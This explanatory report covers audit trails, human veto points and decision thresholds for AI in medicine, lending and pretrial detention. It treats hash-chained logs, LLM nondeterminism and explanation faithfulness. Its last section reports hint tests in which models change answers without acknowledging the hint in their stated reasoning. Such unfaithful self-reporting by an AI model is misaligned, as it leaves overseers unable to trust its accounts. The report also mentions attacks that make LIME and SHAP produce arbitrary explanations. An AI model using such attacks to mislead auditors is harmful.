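# Auditability and Human Veto Points in AI Systems That Make Value Trade-offs in Medicine, Finance and Law

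## What does it mean for an AI decision to be traceable and open to veto?

A decision is traceable when someone can later work out from stored records how it was made. It is open to veto when a named person can stop, change or reverse it. Both properties matter for the AI systems that hospitals, banks and courts use to make value trade-offs, meaning choices that give up some of one good to gain some of another. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cancers must put more people without cancer through unpleasant tests. A bank that wants fewer defaults must turn away some people who would have repaid, and a court that wants less crime by people awaiting trial must jail some who would have committed none.

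Designers often promise traceability, and institutions often need both traceability and a human veto. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised auditing of AI, offers "verifiable audit trails" for legal reasoning and a check of medical reasoning against clinical guidelines. In finance, *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) calls an AI answer without an audit trail "a liability". According to *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), an institution that uses software to help decide a medical appeal or a plea of loan hardship must often explain the outcome in writing, keep a record that a regulator can examine, and give a human real authority before harm occurs. Testing whether a system meets these promises and requirements takes more precise terms.

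### Three cases and the terms they need

The medical case is a model that flags patients for treatment, or for the invasive test that precedes it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of prostate cancer. Doctors generally advise men with a raised level of PSA, a marker in the blood, to have a biopsy, but only a small proportion of these men have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A biopsy is painful and carries a risk of sepsis. A model that estimates each man's chance of high-grade cancer could spare many of these men a biopsy.

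The financial case is a model that scores loan applicants. Lieli and White's *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles* reduces the lending decision to two actions, approve or reject, and two outcomes, repayment or default. The legal case is a model that scores defendants awaiting trial. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release the defendant. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge ordinarily considers the risks that the defendant will miss court dates or engage in new criminal activity. Because nobody has yet found the defendant guilty, there is a consensus that courts should avoid jail unless those risks are high enough.

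In each case the model produces a score, which here estimates the probability that the bad event (cancer, default, a failure on release) is present or will happen. A threshold is the score above or below which the system recommends or takes an action. Suppose the model gives a man a 14 per cent chance of cancer and the threshold is 10 per cent. The 14 per cent is a prediction, "biopsy" is a recommendation, the doctor's order is a decision, and performing the biopsy is its execution. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping these stages separate, which is a good habit because much confusion about who decided what comes from treating them as one.

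An audit trail is an ordered record of what a system received, produced and did, and of what people did in response. For a loan, it would include the application, the version of the model, the estimated default risk, the threshold in force that day, the recommendation, the credit officer's response and the letter that went out. Reconstruction means using this record to work out how a particular decision was made.

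A veto point is a stage at which a named reviewer, such as a doctor, credit officer or judge, can stop, change or reverse a decision. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output. Reviewers may fail to override when they should because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an essay on how AI systems come to mediate official decisions, cites evidence that decision-makers give too much weight to recommendations that look authoritative, even when their accuracy is poor.

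People can oversee an AI system in different ways. A doctor may have to approve each biopsy before anyone acts on the system's score. A credit officer may watch a system that grants and refuses loans by itself, and step in when a case looks wrong. A court administrator may review no individual cases, but check each quarter how many defendants the courts detained in each risk band and how many of those released were arrested again. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call work on single outputs real-time oversight, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. They call work on aggregate results, which may lead to retraining the model, systemic oversight, and they add a compliance layer for officers who enforce regulations and contracts.

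Only approval and live monitoring give anyone a veto over a particular person's case. A quarterly review can change the threshold for later defendants, but it comes too late for those already assessed. "Human oversight" can mean any of these arrangements, so anyone reading a law that mandates it, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, has to check which one it requires. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US government agencies state whether a human reviews every output, only flagged cases or none, and whether reviewers use their discretion in practice.

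### Why every threshold contains a value judgement

A threshold looks like a technical setting. It follows from a comparison of harms, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let p be the probability that the bad event is present or will happen. Acting when there was no need is a false alarm, and its cost is C_FP (for "false positive"). Holding back when there was need is a miss, at cost C_FN ("false negative"). Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better course when

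(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule: act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general version for machine learning, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the rule in exactly this form. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. The costs can also be something other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

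Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so her threshold is a 10 per cent risk. The odds at that risk are 1 to 9, which means she counts a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Putting that ratio into the rule gives her threshold again, 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. By her own weighting, she is right to biopsy all the men at exactly that threshold, even though nine in ten of them have no high-grade cancer.

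For the loan, suppose the bank earns 500 if the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on default. If the action is refusal, the bank should take it once the default risk passes 500 / (500 + 5,000), or about 9.1 per cent. Lieli and White's formula gives the equivalent rule for approval, which is to approve when the probability of repayment exceeds 1 / (1 + 500/5,000), or about 90.9 per cent.

For detention, it is more useful to work backwards from the threshold to the value judgment it implies. Suppose a court's guidelines recommend jail once the risk reaches 0.25. Setting C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) equal to 0.25 gives C_FN = 3 × C_FP. Whoever set that threshold decided, knowingly or not, that a failure on release is three times as bad as a needless detention.

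| Case | Action | False alarm | Miss | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | Biopsy | Biopsy without high-grade cancer | High-grade cancer not found | 9 | 0.10 |
| Loan | Refusal | Refusing someone who would have repaid | Lending to someone who defaults | 10 | 0.091 |
| Pretrial | Detention | Jailing someone who would have done no harm | Failure on release | 3 | 0.25 |

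The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing deserves suspicion in the courtroom. Jail also harms the defendant who would have offended. If every detention does harm D and every failure on release does harm H, detention is worthwhile only when p × H exceeds D, and a threshold of 0.25 then implies that a failure is four times as bad as a detention. (The factor of three is what remains after subtracting the detention itself.)

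Stevenson and Mayson do the accounting this way in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* because, they argue, the ban on punishment before trial forbids any discount on the defendant's suffering. They asked survey respondents how much jail time would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. H therefore equals D when a month's detention is weighed against an assault. That raises the threshold to 1, so only the certainty of a serious assault would justify the month. Yet in studies of one widely used risk tool, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 per cent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month each to expect to prevent one. The survey answers are hypothetical choices and leave out wider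 effects, such as fear in a neighbourhood or the cost of running a jail. Still, the gap between 0.25 and 1 is too large to blame on survey noise, and it comes entirely from how the harms are weighed.

Keeping the default threshold is still a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Standard software sets the threshold at 0.5 unless someone changes it, as scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* explains. By the rule, 0.5 is correct only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which few doctors would say of cancer. The scikit-learn example uses a well-known set of German credit records with a cost table that counts accepting a bad borrower as five times worse than refusing a good one, which puts the threshold at one in six.

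Elkan had objected to that table because it counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost but leaves out the profit earned by accepting one. A bank that accepts one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each ends up 4 units worse off, while a bank that makes four good loans ends up 4 units better off. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6. The error happens not to change the threshold, but an auditor who added up the recorded costs to judge the bank's results would get the wrong total.

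### Wrong about the facts, or wrong about the values

The model puts a man's risk at 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold for recommending a biopsy. His doctor, reviewing the recommendation at the veto point, wants to overrule it. She may think the estimate is wrong because she knows a recent infection raised his PSA, and the model takes no account of infections. Or she may accept the estimate but still think a biopsy is a mistake because he is eighty, in poor health and dreads the procedure.

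Follow-up data can settle the disagreement about the 14 per cent. Among a large group of men who receive that score, about 14 in 100 should turn out to have high-grade cancer. If the figure is only 5 in 100 among those with a recent infection, the doctor was right. Outcomes can correct p in this way, but they can't test her objection to the weighing, because however many are collected, they don't determine how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy. If the man goes without a biopsy and a cancer is found three years later, that does not prove her wrong. She never denied that it might happen, and a 14 per cent risk comes true about one time in seven. Lieli and White make the same distinction in lending, where the probability of default is an unknown fact of "nature" and the cutoff is "completely determined by the decision maker's preferences".

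*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compares several biopsy thresholds for a recent prostate cancer model with a fixed rule that doctors already use. At 25 per cent, the model avoided 44 biopsies without missing any additional significant cancers. At 30 per cent, it avoided 65 but missed 6 more significant cancers. Raising the threshold from 25 to 30 per cent therefore avoids 21 more biopsies but misses 6 more cancers, or one for every 3.5 biopsies avoided. A doctor who considers a missed cancer as bad as nine biopsies would choose the lower threshold, while a patient who considers it as bad as two would choose the higher one, even if they agree on the model's score and all the facts.

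Specialists differ here too. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable for anyone to demand more than a 20 per cent risk before accepting a prostate biopsy. The nomogram study tested thresholds from 20 per cent upwards and found the highest net benefit at 25 per cent. Differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, and any remaining gap reflects disagreement over how much a biopsy matters.

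Some ways of weighing values are still worse than others. US law forbids lenders from acting on a preference against applicants of a particular race or sex, however sincerely they hold it. A decision-maker's choices must also be consistent. One judge who detains defendants at a risk of 0.2 and another who detains them at 0.4 may simply value liberty differently. But no threshold can justify a judge who releases riskier defendants and jails safer ones when their cases are alike in every other respect she could properly care about.

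Researchers can use this to find factual errors without first settling what judges should value. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, the economist Ashesh Rambachan relaxed the usual assumptions about judges' aims and still estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites work by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull which found that judges' own preferences also explain a meaningful part of the variation in bail outcomes. When a judge overrides the score, she may therefore be correcting an error, making one or applying different values, and the override alone is not enough to tell which.

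The cost terms also mix factual assumptions with value choices. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, derived thresholds for a model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke, in data from wearable sensors. As the assumed yearly risk of stroke after a missed case rose from 2.5 to 3.7 to 5.5 per cent, the threshold fell from 0.381 to 0.293 to 0.218. The cost assigned to a stroke stayed the same, so the change came entirely from a factual assumption. Bench, who calls the model a toy, also made a value choice by counting costs in money rather than in lives or quality of life. A cardiologist who thinks the threshold is too high might disagree with the stroke figures or with the decision to count in money, and she cannot know which unless someone has recorded both.

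Caputo uses the term "values laundering" for hiding a normative choice behind an appearance of algorithmic neutrality, a particular danger where reasonable people disagree even though the science is settled. Some designers state their value choices openly. *Triage Score* (2026), a proposed pretrial instrument, assigns an explicit utility to each pairing of a decision (release, low bail, high bail or remand) with its outcome, and adds weighted terms for what would have happened under the decisions the judge did not take. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donor kidneys, reports results across cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which by the rule correspond to thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.10. Where a language model makes the trade-off, there may be no written ratio to inspect, and researchers have to infer the model's priorities from its choices.

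### Four claims that can be tested

The statement "Every decision is traceable and an expert can overrule it" contains four claims, and a system can satisfy any one of them while failing the rest.

A decision is traceable only if its record is complete. One way to test this is to ask someone who was not involved to reconstruct an old decision from its audit trail. For a loan decision, the record needs the threshold applied and the costs behind it as well as the score, because the most profitable cutoff varies with the terms of the loan, as Lieli and White show. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that accountability also depends on being able to reconstruct what a system excluded, such as a line of precedents that a legal research tool never showed the judge.

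A complete record can still contain reasons that had nothing to do with the outcome. Calling the reasons faithful is a separate claim that each one influenced the decision and that removing it could change the result. If a bank's rejection letter cites a short credit history, an auditor can lengthen the history, rerun the application and see whether the estimate changes. Caputo wants official explanations to give the actual reasons for a decision rather than a justification written afterwards, and concedes that explanations written by humans have the same weakness.

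The reviewer must also be able to act. Gaube and colleagues require that reviewers have both the understanding to recognise when something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. A credit officer who sees only "refuse", or who sees everything but lacks permission to change the decision, has no useful veto. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Review is nominal if it exists on paper but does not change wrong decisions.

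The last claim, that the reviewer's actions improve outcomes, is the hardest to establish, because a reviewer with full power to act may use it badly. Judging her requires both her catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she overrules, and her false-override rate, which is the share of its right outputs that she overrules. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40 per cent corrects 40 of those errors. If her false-override rate is 5 per cent, she also introduces 45 errors among the 900 cases that were right, leaving five more errors than before. That count treats all errors as equal. Suppose instead that one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies. If the 40 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 45 new ones were needless biopsies, she has prevented harm equal to 360 needless biopsies and caused harm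 equal to 45. With the two kinds of error reversed, she has done far more harm than good.

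## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed later?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan of 6,000 in October 2026. A statistical model scores the applicant's risk of default. A language model, which is a system trained to produce text, then reads her bank statements and the bank's lending policy and writes a short summary for the credit officer, who decides. The bank has the same costs as in the earlier loan example, so it refuses above a risk of 0.091. The applicant complains, and an auditor who took no part in the decision opens the record, which in this invented case looks like this:

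| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417, 9 October 2026, 14:02 |
| Input as the system saw it | Loan 6,000 over 36 months; monthly income 2,150; debts 7,400; credit history 14 months. Copy of the scanned form |
| Models and prompt | Scoring model 4.2; language model, exact version; version of the software running it; temperature 0; prompt template 17 |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, edition of 1 September 2026, sections 3 and 7; bank statements, July to September. Copies of each |
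| Threshold and weights | Refuse above 0.091; lost profit 500, loss on default 5,000; approved by the head of credit risk, 2 March 2026 |
| Output and uncertainty | Default risk 0.118, range 0.079 to 0.162; recommendation "refuse"; full text of the summary |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, recommendation and summary, for 41 seconds. Behind a link she did not open: the range and the scanned form |
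| Reviewer's action and reason | L. Moreau, credit officer, empowered to approve up to 10,000; accepted the refusal; "short credit history" |
| Final effect | Refusal letter sent 16:30, copy stored; no money paid out |

The auditor starts with the input and finds that the applicant wrote an income of 2,510 on the scanned form, but the scanning software passed 2,150 to the model. When she corrects the figure and runs scoring model 4.2 again, the risk falls from 0.118 to 0.086. With the wrong figure, the expected cost was 0.882 × 500 = 441 for refusing and 0.118 × 5,000 = 590 for lending, so refusing was correct under the bank's rule. With the right figure, the expected cost is 457 for refusing and 430 for lending, so the bank should have lent. If the log had held only the score and the outcome, she would have had no reason to suspect an error.

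Other fields in the record help explain why the officer missed the mistake. Her screen did not show the form or the range of the estimate, which straddled the threshold. Time on screen is weak evidence of attention, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it, but the 41 seconds she had this file open were too few to check the form against three months of statements.

The record should include the threshold's date and approver because the bank may have changed the threshold since the decision. These details are easy to leave out. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for evidence about single AI decisions. It acknowledges that the format's core names the policy behind a decision but does not require a copy of the policy as it stood that day, so a bank using the format would have to add one. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a small logging library, provides an entry for a human's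 sign-off, but the bank would have to add the information that person had when signing off.

The last row is needed because a recorded refusal does not show that the letter went out. Abak keeps separate records of the decision, the resulting instruction, its execution and the effect that someone later observes. If an officer approves 8,000 and the payment system pays 80,000, comparing the authorised action with the executed one exposes the error. Abak also records, for each effect, whether the observer was independent of whoever carried out the action, since a payment system's report on its own payments is weaker evidence than the customer's bank statement.

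### Making later changes visible

An applicant has little reason to trust a record that the bank can edit without being detected. The 2026 designs address this with hash chains, a technique much older than language models.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the record gives a completely different hash. Two different records with the same hash are called a collision, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

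To chain the records, the logging software computes each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The chain begins from an agreed value h_0, such as a string of zeros.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that adds the record to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last three digits. Each of the three records contains only a risk score in thousandths. The scores are 64, 118 and 203, and the second belongs to the refused loan. The first hash is 7 × (0 + 64) = 448. The second is 7 × (448 + 118) = 3,962, which leaves 962, and the third is 7 × (962 + 203) = 8,155, which leaves 155. Someone at the bank then changes 118 to 181 to make a marginal refusal look clear-cut.

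| Record | Original score | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 448 | 448 |
| 2 | 118 (changed to 181) | 962 | 403 |
| 3 | 203 | 155 | 242 |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 403, but the hash in the log is 962. If the forger also replaces the 962, the third record fails the check, because its hash of 155 was computed from 962. To make the log consistent again, he must rewrite every later hash, and the last one becomes 242. Anyone outside the bank who kept a note of 155 can then show that the log has changed.

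The toy rule is easy to cheat because a score of 1,118 leaves the same last three digits as 118. A proper hash function prevents this. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different chains cannot end in the same hash unless someone has found a collision, meaning two different inputs that give the same output. For chains of equal length, the proof starts from the matching final hashes. If the inputs to that last step differ, they form a collision. If they match, the comparison moves back one record. Since the chains differ somewhere, it must eventually reach a collision. Chains of unequal length need a further safeguard, because the shorter one may run out before any difference appears. A position number inside each record, which Nakrani's library includes, is enough.

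Checking one record this way means recomputing the chain, but a Merkle tree shortens the work. With four records, the software hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single value, the Merkle root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the bank supplies the hash of record 4 and the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and anyone with record 3 can compute the rest and compare the result with the root. For 100,000 records, the bank needs to supply at most 17 hashes. The applicant could check that her refusal is in the log without seeing anyone else's.

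Someone outside the bank must then hold the root or the last hash. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a gateway that checks and logs the actions of AI agents and periodically sends Merkle roots to a timestamping service. If the EU recognises the service as "qualified", the law presumes that the stamped data are intact. Abak has an independent witness sign a statement giving the number of records in the chain, its last hash and the time the witness saw it.

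### What an intact chain leaves open

The chain in the loan case would protect the misread income of 2,150 as well as it would the correct figure, because it shows only that an entry has not changed since someone wrote it, not that the entry was true. Abak points out that anyone with a valid signing key can sign a false report.

The chain also does not reveal decisions that nobody logged. Racioppi proposes placing the logging software between the AI agent and its tools, and having those tools reject all other connections. This covers the agent's actions but not those a credit officer takes by telephone. A simpler check is to compare the number of refusal letters sent with the number of refusals in the log.

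Deleting records from the end of the log is harder to notice than editing the middle. If the forger deletes the third record along with its hash, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 962. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges this gap in its own hash-chained log. A witness who signed for three records ending in 155 would expose the deletion. If the witness last signed after the second record, nothing would expose it, so the bank can drop any entries added since the last signature without being detected. A dishonest witness could also sign different versions of the log for different people, which would be discovered only if those people compared their versions.

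Records can also be lost by accident. Software usually acknowledges a decision before the record is safely on disk, so a crash at that moment can erase the evidence of a decision that has already taken effect. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how much waiting for the disk slows a system. On one Apple computer, a prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't wait, and about 242 a second with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds when it waited each time. A bank deciding a few thousand loans a day would not notice the difference, but a card company screening every payment would. The prototype also gives the caller a signed receipt stating whether the record is safely stored, and whoever keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry.

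The designs differ in how far anyone has tested them:

| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 2,000 random edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions | All detected |
| Abak | The project's own release checks; a verification program by an outside developer | 54 of 54 passed; agreement on 17 of 18 cases |
| Beshane | Speed and recovery after a restart, on one computer | 100,000 records reloaded and checked in about a second |
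| Kao | Mathematical proofs; speed of a prototype | Small, predictable cost per record |
| Racioppi | None yet, only a published plan for measurements | |

Nakrani's perfect score is what the mathematics predicts, so it confirms that the program follows its design. The outside check of Abak's format is stronger evidence, although the developer already had the expected answers, and nobody outside the project has yet written both a program that produces records and one that verifies them for the same version. The tests cover speed, conformity to a specification and the detection of tampering, but in none of them did an auditor try to reconstruct an old decision.

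### Why running the model again may give a different answer

The scoring model is a fixed formula, so the auditor could reproduce its score by rerunning the same version on the same inputs. The language model's summary is harder to reproduce. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes the probability of every candidate and normally selects one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always selects the most probable token, which ought to make its output repeatable.

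In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to a model with 235 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers). The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

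The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The summary of one applicant's file can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, doesn't prevent this because the seed doesn't affect the batches.

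These rounding differences matter most when the model's output is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities shift between runs and found negligible effects for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. If a recommendation depends on a single word such as "refuse", borderline cases are probably the least repeatable, and they are also the ones applicants are likely to contest. Storing the probability of that word would let an auditor see how close the decision was.

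Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested the repeatability of five models on three financial tasks at IBM. The tasks were answering questions from the annual filings of three US banks, writing client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical text every time, while a model with 120 billion did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 36 per cent). Two mid-sized models gave identical text in 75 and 56 per cent of runs on the questions about filings, and in all runs on the database queries.

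Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less stable, and that banks should use small models for regulated work. The result from Thinking Machines Lab is evidence against the first claim. After its engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, their much larger model produced 1,000 identical texts out of 1,000. The software that runs a model is a more likely cause of instability than the number of parameters. The small models' perfect scores are also based on just 16 runs each, and the lower bound of their confidence interval is 80.6 per cent.

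Repeatable answers take longer to compute. In the engineers' speed test, on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with the rewritten arithmetic and 26 without it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a newer method, LLM-42, which checks the computation, and redoes it if necessary, only for requests that need a repeatable answer. A bank could then do the extra computation only for loan decisions.

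Checking whether two runs produce identical text is different from checking whether they reach the same decision. The first split in the 1,000 texts changed no fact, because Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City. A bank could tolerate 80 wordings of the same refusal, but not two texts that match except that one ends in "approve". *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (October 2026) argues that differences between runs matter when they affect properties relevant to the process. Khatchadourian and Franco include a "decision flip rate" among their measures, but their headline figures are based on exact text. There is evidence that answers can change as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same set of tasks moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero, which is only possible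 if some of the answers changed.

A bank can measure this by submitting the same application many times and counting how often the recommendation changes. Sixteen runs would be too few, because even if the recommendation never changed, the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent. If it never changed in 300 runs, the upper limit would fall to about 1 per cent.

By the time someone complains, the model may also have been withdrawn or the software around it changed. Khatchadourian and Franco note that Google withdrew its Gemma model from its AI Studio service in November 2025. A bank that runs its own copy of a model can keep the old version, but one that rents access depends on the provider. Khatchadourian and Franco also mention a fault at Anthropic in September 2025, when a wrongly compiled piece of sampling software made the Claude model produce anomalies at certain batch sizes. A log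 with only the model's name would not reveal such a fault. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different results over time and supplies a "fingerprint" field to help them track changes, so the record should include that field.

The documents also change. If the bank revised its lending policy in November, a rerun in December would give the model different text. Khatchadourian and Franco therefore log the version of the document collection and the passages that the model received, and they fix the order of the passages because changing the order changes the prompt. The record should still contain the summary that the officer read, because a rerun can help test how the model behaves but cannot recover an unsaved summary.

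### Personal data in the log

The loan record contains the applicant's income, debts and bank statements, as well as a named employee's working pace. European data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and in some circumstances people can have their data erased. Erasure is hard to reconcile with a hash chain, because deleting a record breaks the links after it just as tampering would.

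The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. The bank can then delete a file and the chain will still pass its checks. Nakrani, Racioppi and Beshane all use some form of this. In Racioppi's design, people correct records by adding entries without deleting anything, so the applicant's true income would go into a new record that refers to the old one.

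Abak warns, however, that hashing does not protect guessable data, because anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A century contains about 36,500 dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second. The standard defence is to add a long random secret, called a salt, before hashing, and to destroy the salt along with the data. Abak suggests salting as a possible addition, but the current format doesn't include it. The size of an entry can also reveal information. Kao observes that an unusually large record in a hospital log may mean that the patient had a scan, which is one reason why all of Kao's entries have the same length.

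A hash cannot replace the data in a reconstruction. Beshane's prototype stores a hash of each request instead of the request itself. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a text she is given is the original, but if nobody kept the text, she has nothing to check. If the bank had kept only a hash of the scanned form, nobody could have found the misread income. The bank therefore has to keep the readable file for at least as long as the applicant can contest the decision. It can limit the harm by restricting who opens the file and by deleting it, with its salt, when that period ends.

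### Logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logs, is complete or nearly complete. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives its number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German edition as a project.

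A European companion, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act but is further behind. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft has organisations use their own risk management to identify which events to log. If the final text keeps that approach, a bank might log the officer's 41 seconds only if its own risk assessment lists hurried reviews as a risk.

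## Do the recorded reasons match what drove the decision?

The credit officer in the loan example gave "short credit history" as her reason for accepting the refusal. Suppose the auditor tests that reason by lengthening the history from 14 months to 60 and rerunning the scoring model with the misread income still in place. The risk falls from 0.118 to 0.112, still well above the bank's threshold of 0.091. Correcting the income had lowered it to 0.086. The misread income caused the refusal, and the credit history made almost no difference, although it is a sensible concern for a lender. The hash chain would preserve the officer's entry but would not check whether her reason was correct.

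A reason can be plausible (convincing to a knowledgeable reader) without being faithful (matching what drove the decision). *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg and warns that in law an unfaithful explanation can look principled while hiding a biased or arbitrary pattern.

The auditor can rerun the model, but she can't test the officer's reasoning in the same way. The officer may really have been thinking about the credit history when she accepted the recommendation. Changing one reason at a time can also mislead. If an applicant has both too little income and too much debt, fixing only one won't reverse the refusal, even though both are real reasons for it. A fairer test removes all the stated reasons at once.

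### Explanations computed after the fact

Many scoring models produce a number and no reasons, so separate software works out the reasons afterwards by varying the inputs and seeing how the score changes. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which divides the score among the inputs using a game-theory rule for sharing a joint payoff. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) describes both as fragile. It cites Slack and colleagues, who built attacks that made both methods give arbitrary explanations, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found that the explanation of a case depends on which neighbouring cases the method examines. A lender could therefore give misleading reasons deliberately, by using such an attack, or unknowingly, because of which neighbouring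 cases the method examined.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Suppose a model gives refusal a score of 0.80 for an applicant with a short credit history, heavy debts and a steady job. The score is 0.75 if only the credit history is kept and 0.65 if only the debts are kept. The history is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, which measures whether a reason is enough to support the decision by itself. But deleting only the history from the full application lowers the score to 0.60, while deleting only the debts lowers it to 0.40. The debts are therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, which measures how far the decision depends on the reason.

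Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. Hearing about the debts would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Shanklin and colleagues also examined one US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons lenders must give refused borrowers, and found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the record names the measure.

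### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A language model can give reasons in its own words, often as a chain of thought, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer. Researchers commonly test whether this text reflects what drove the answer by adding a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that, say, a professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint changed the outcome, so a faithful account should mention it.

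Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. When a model switched its answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a keyword count, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The bank's credit officer sees only the final summary. If the log holds nothing else, the auditor does not have the text most likely to reveal what influenced the decision.

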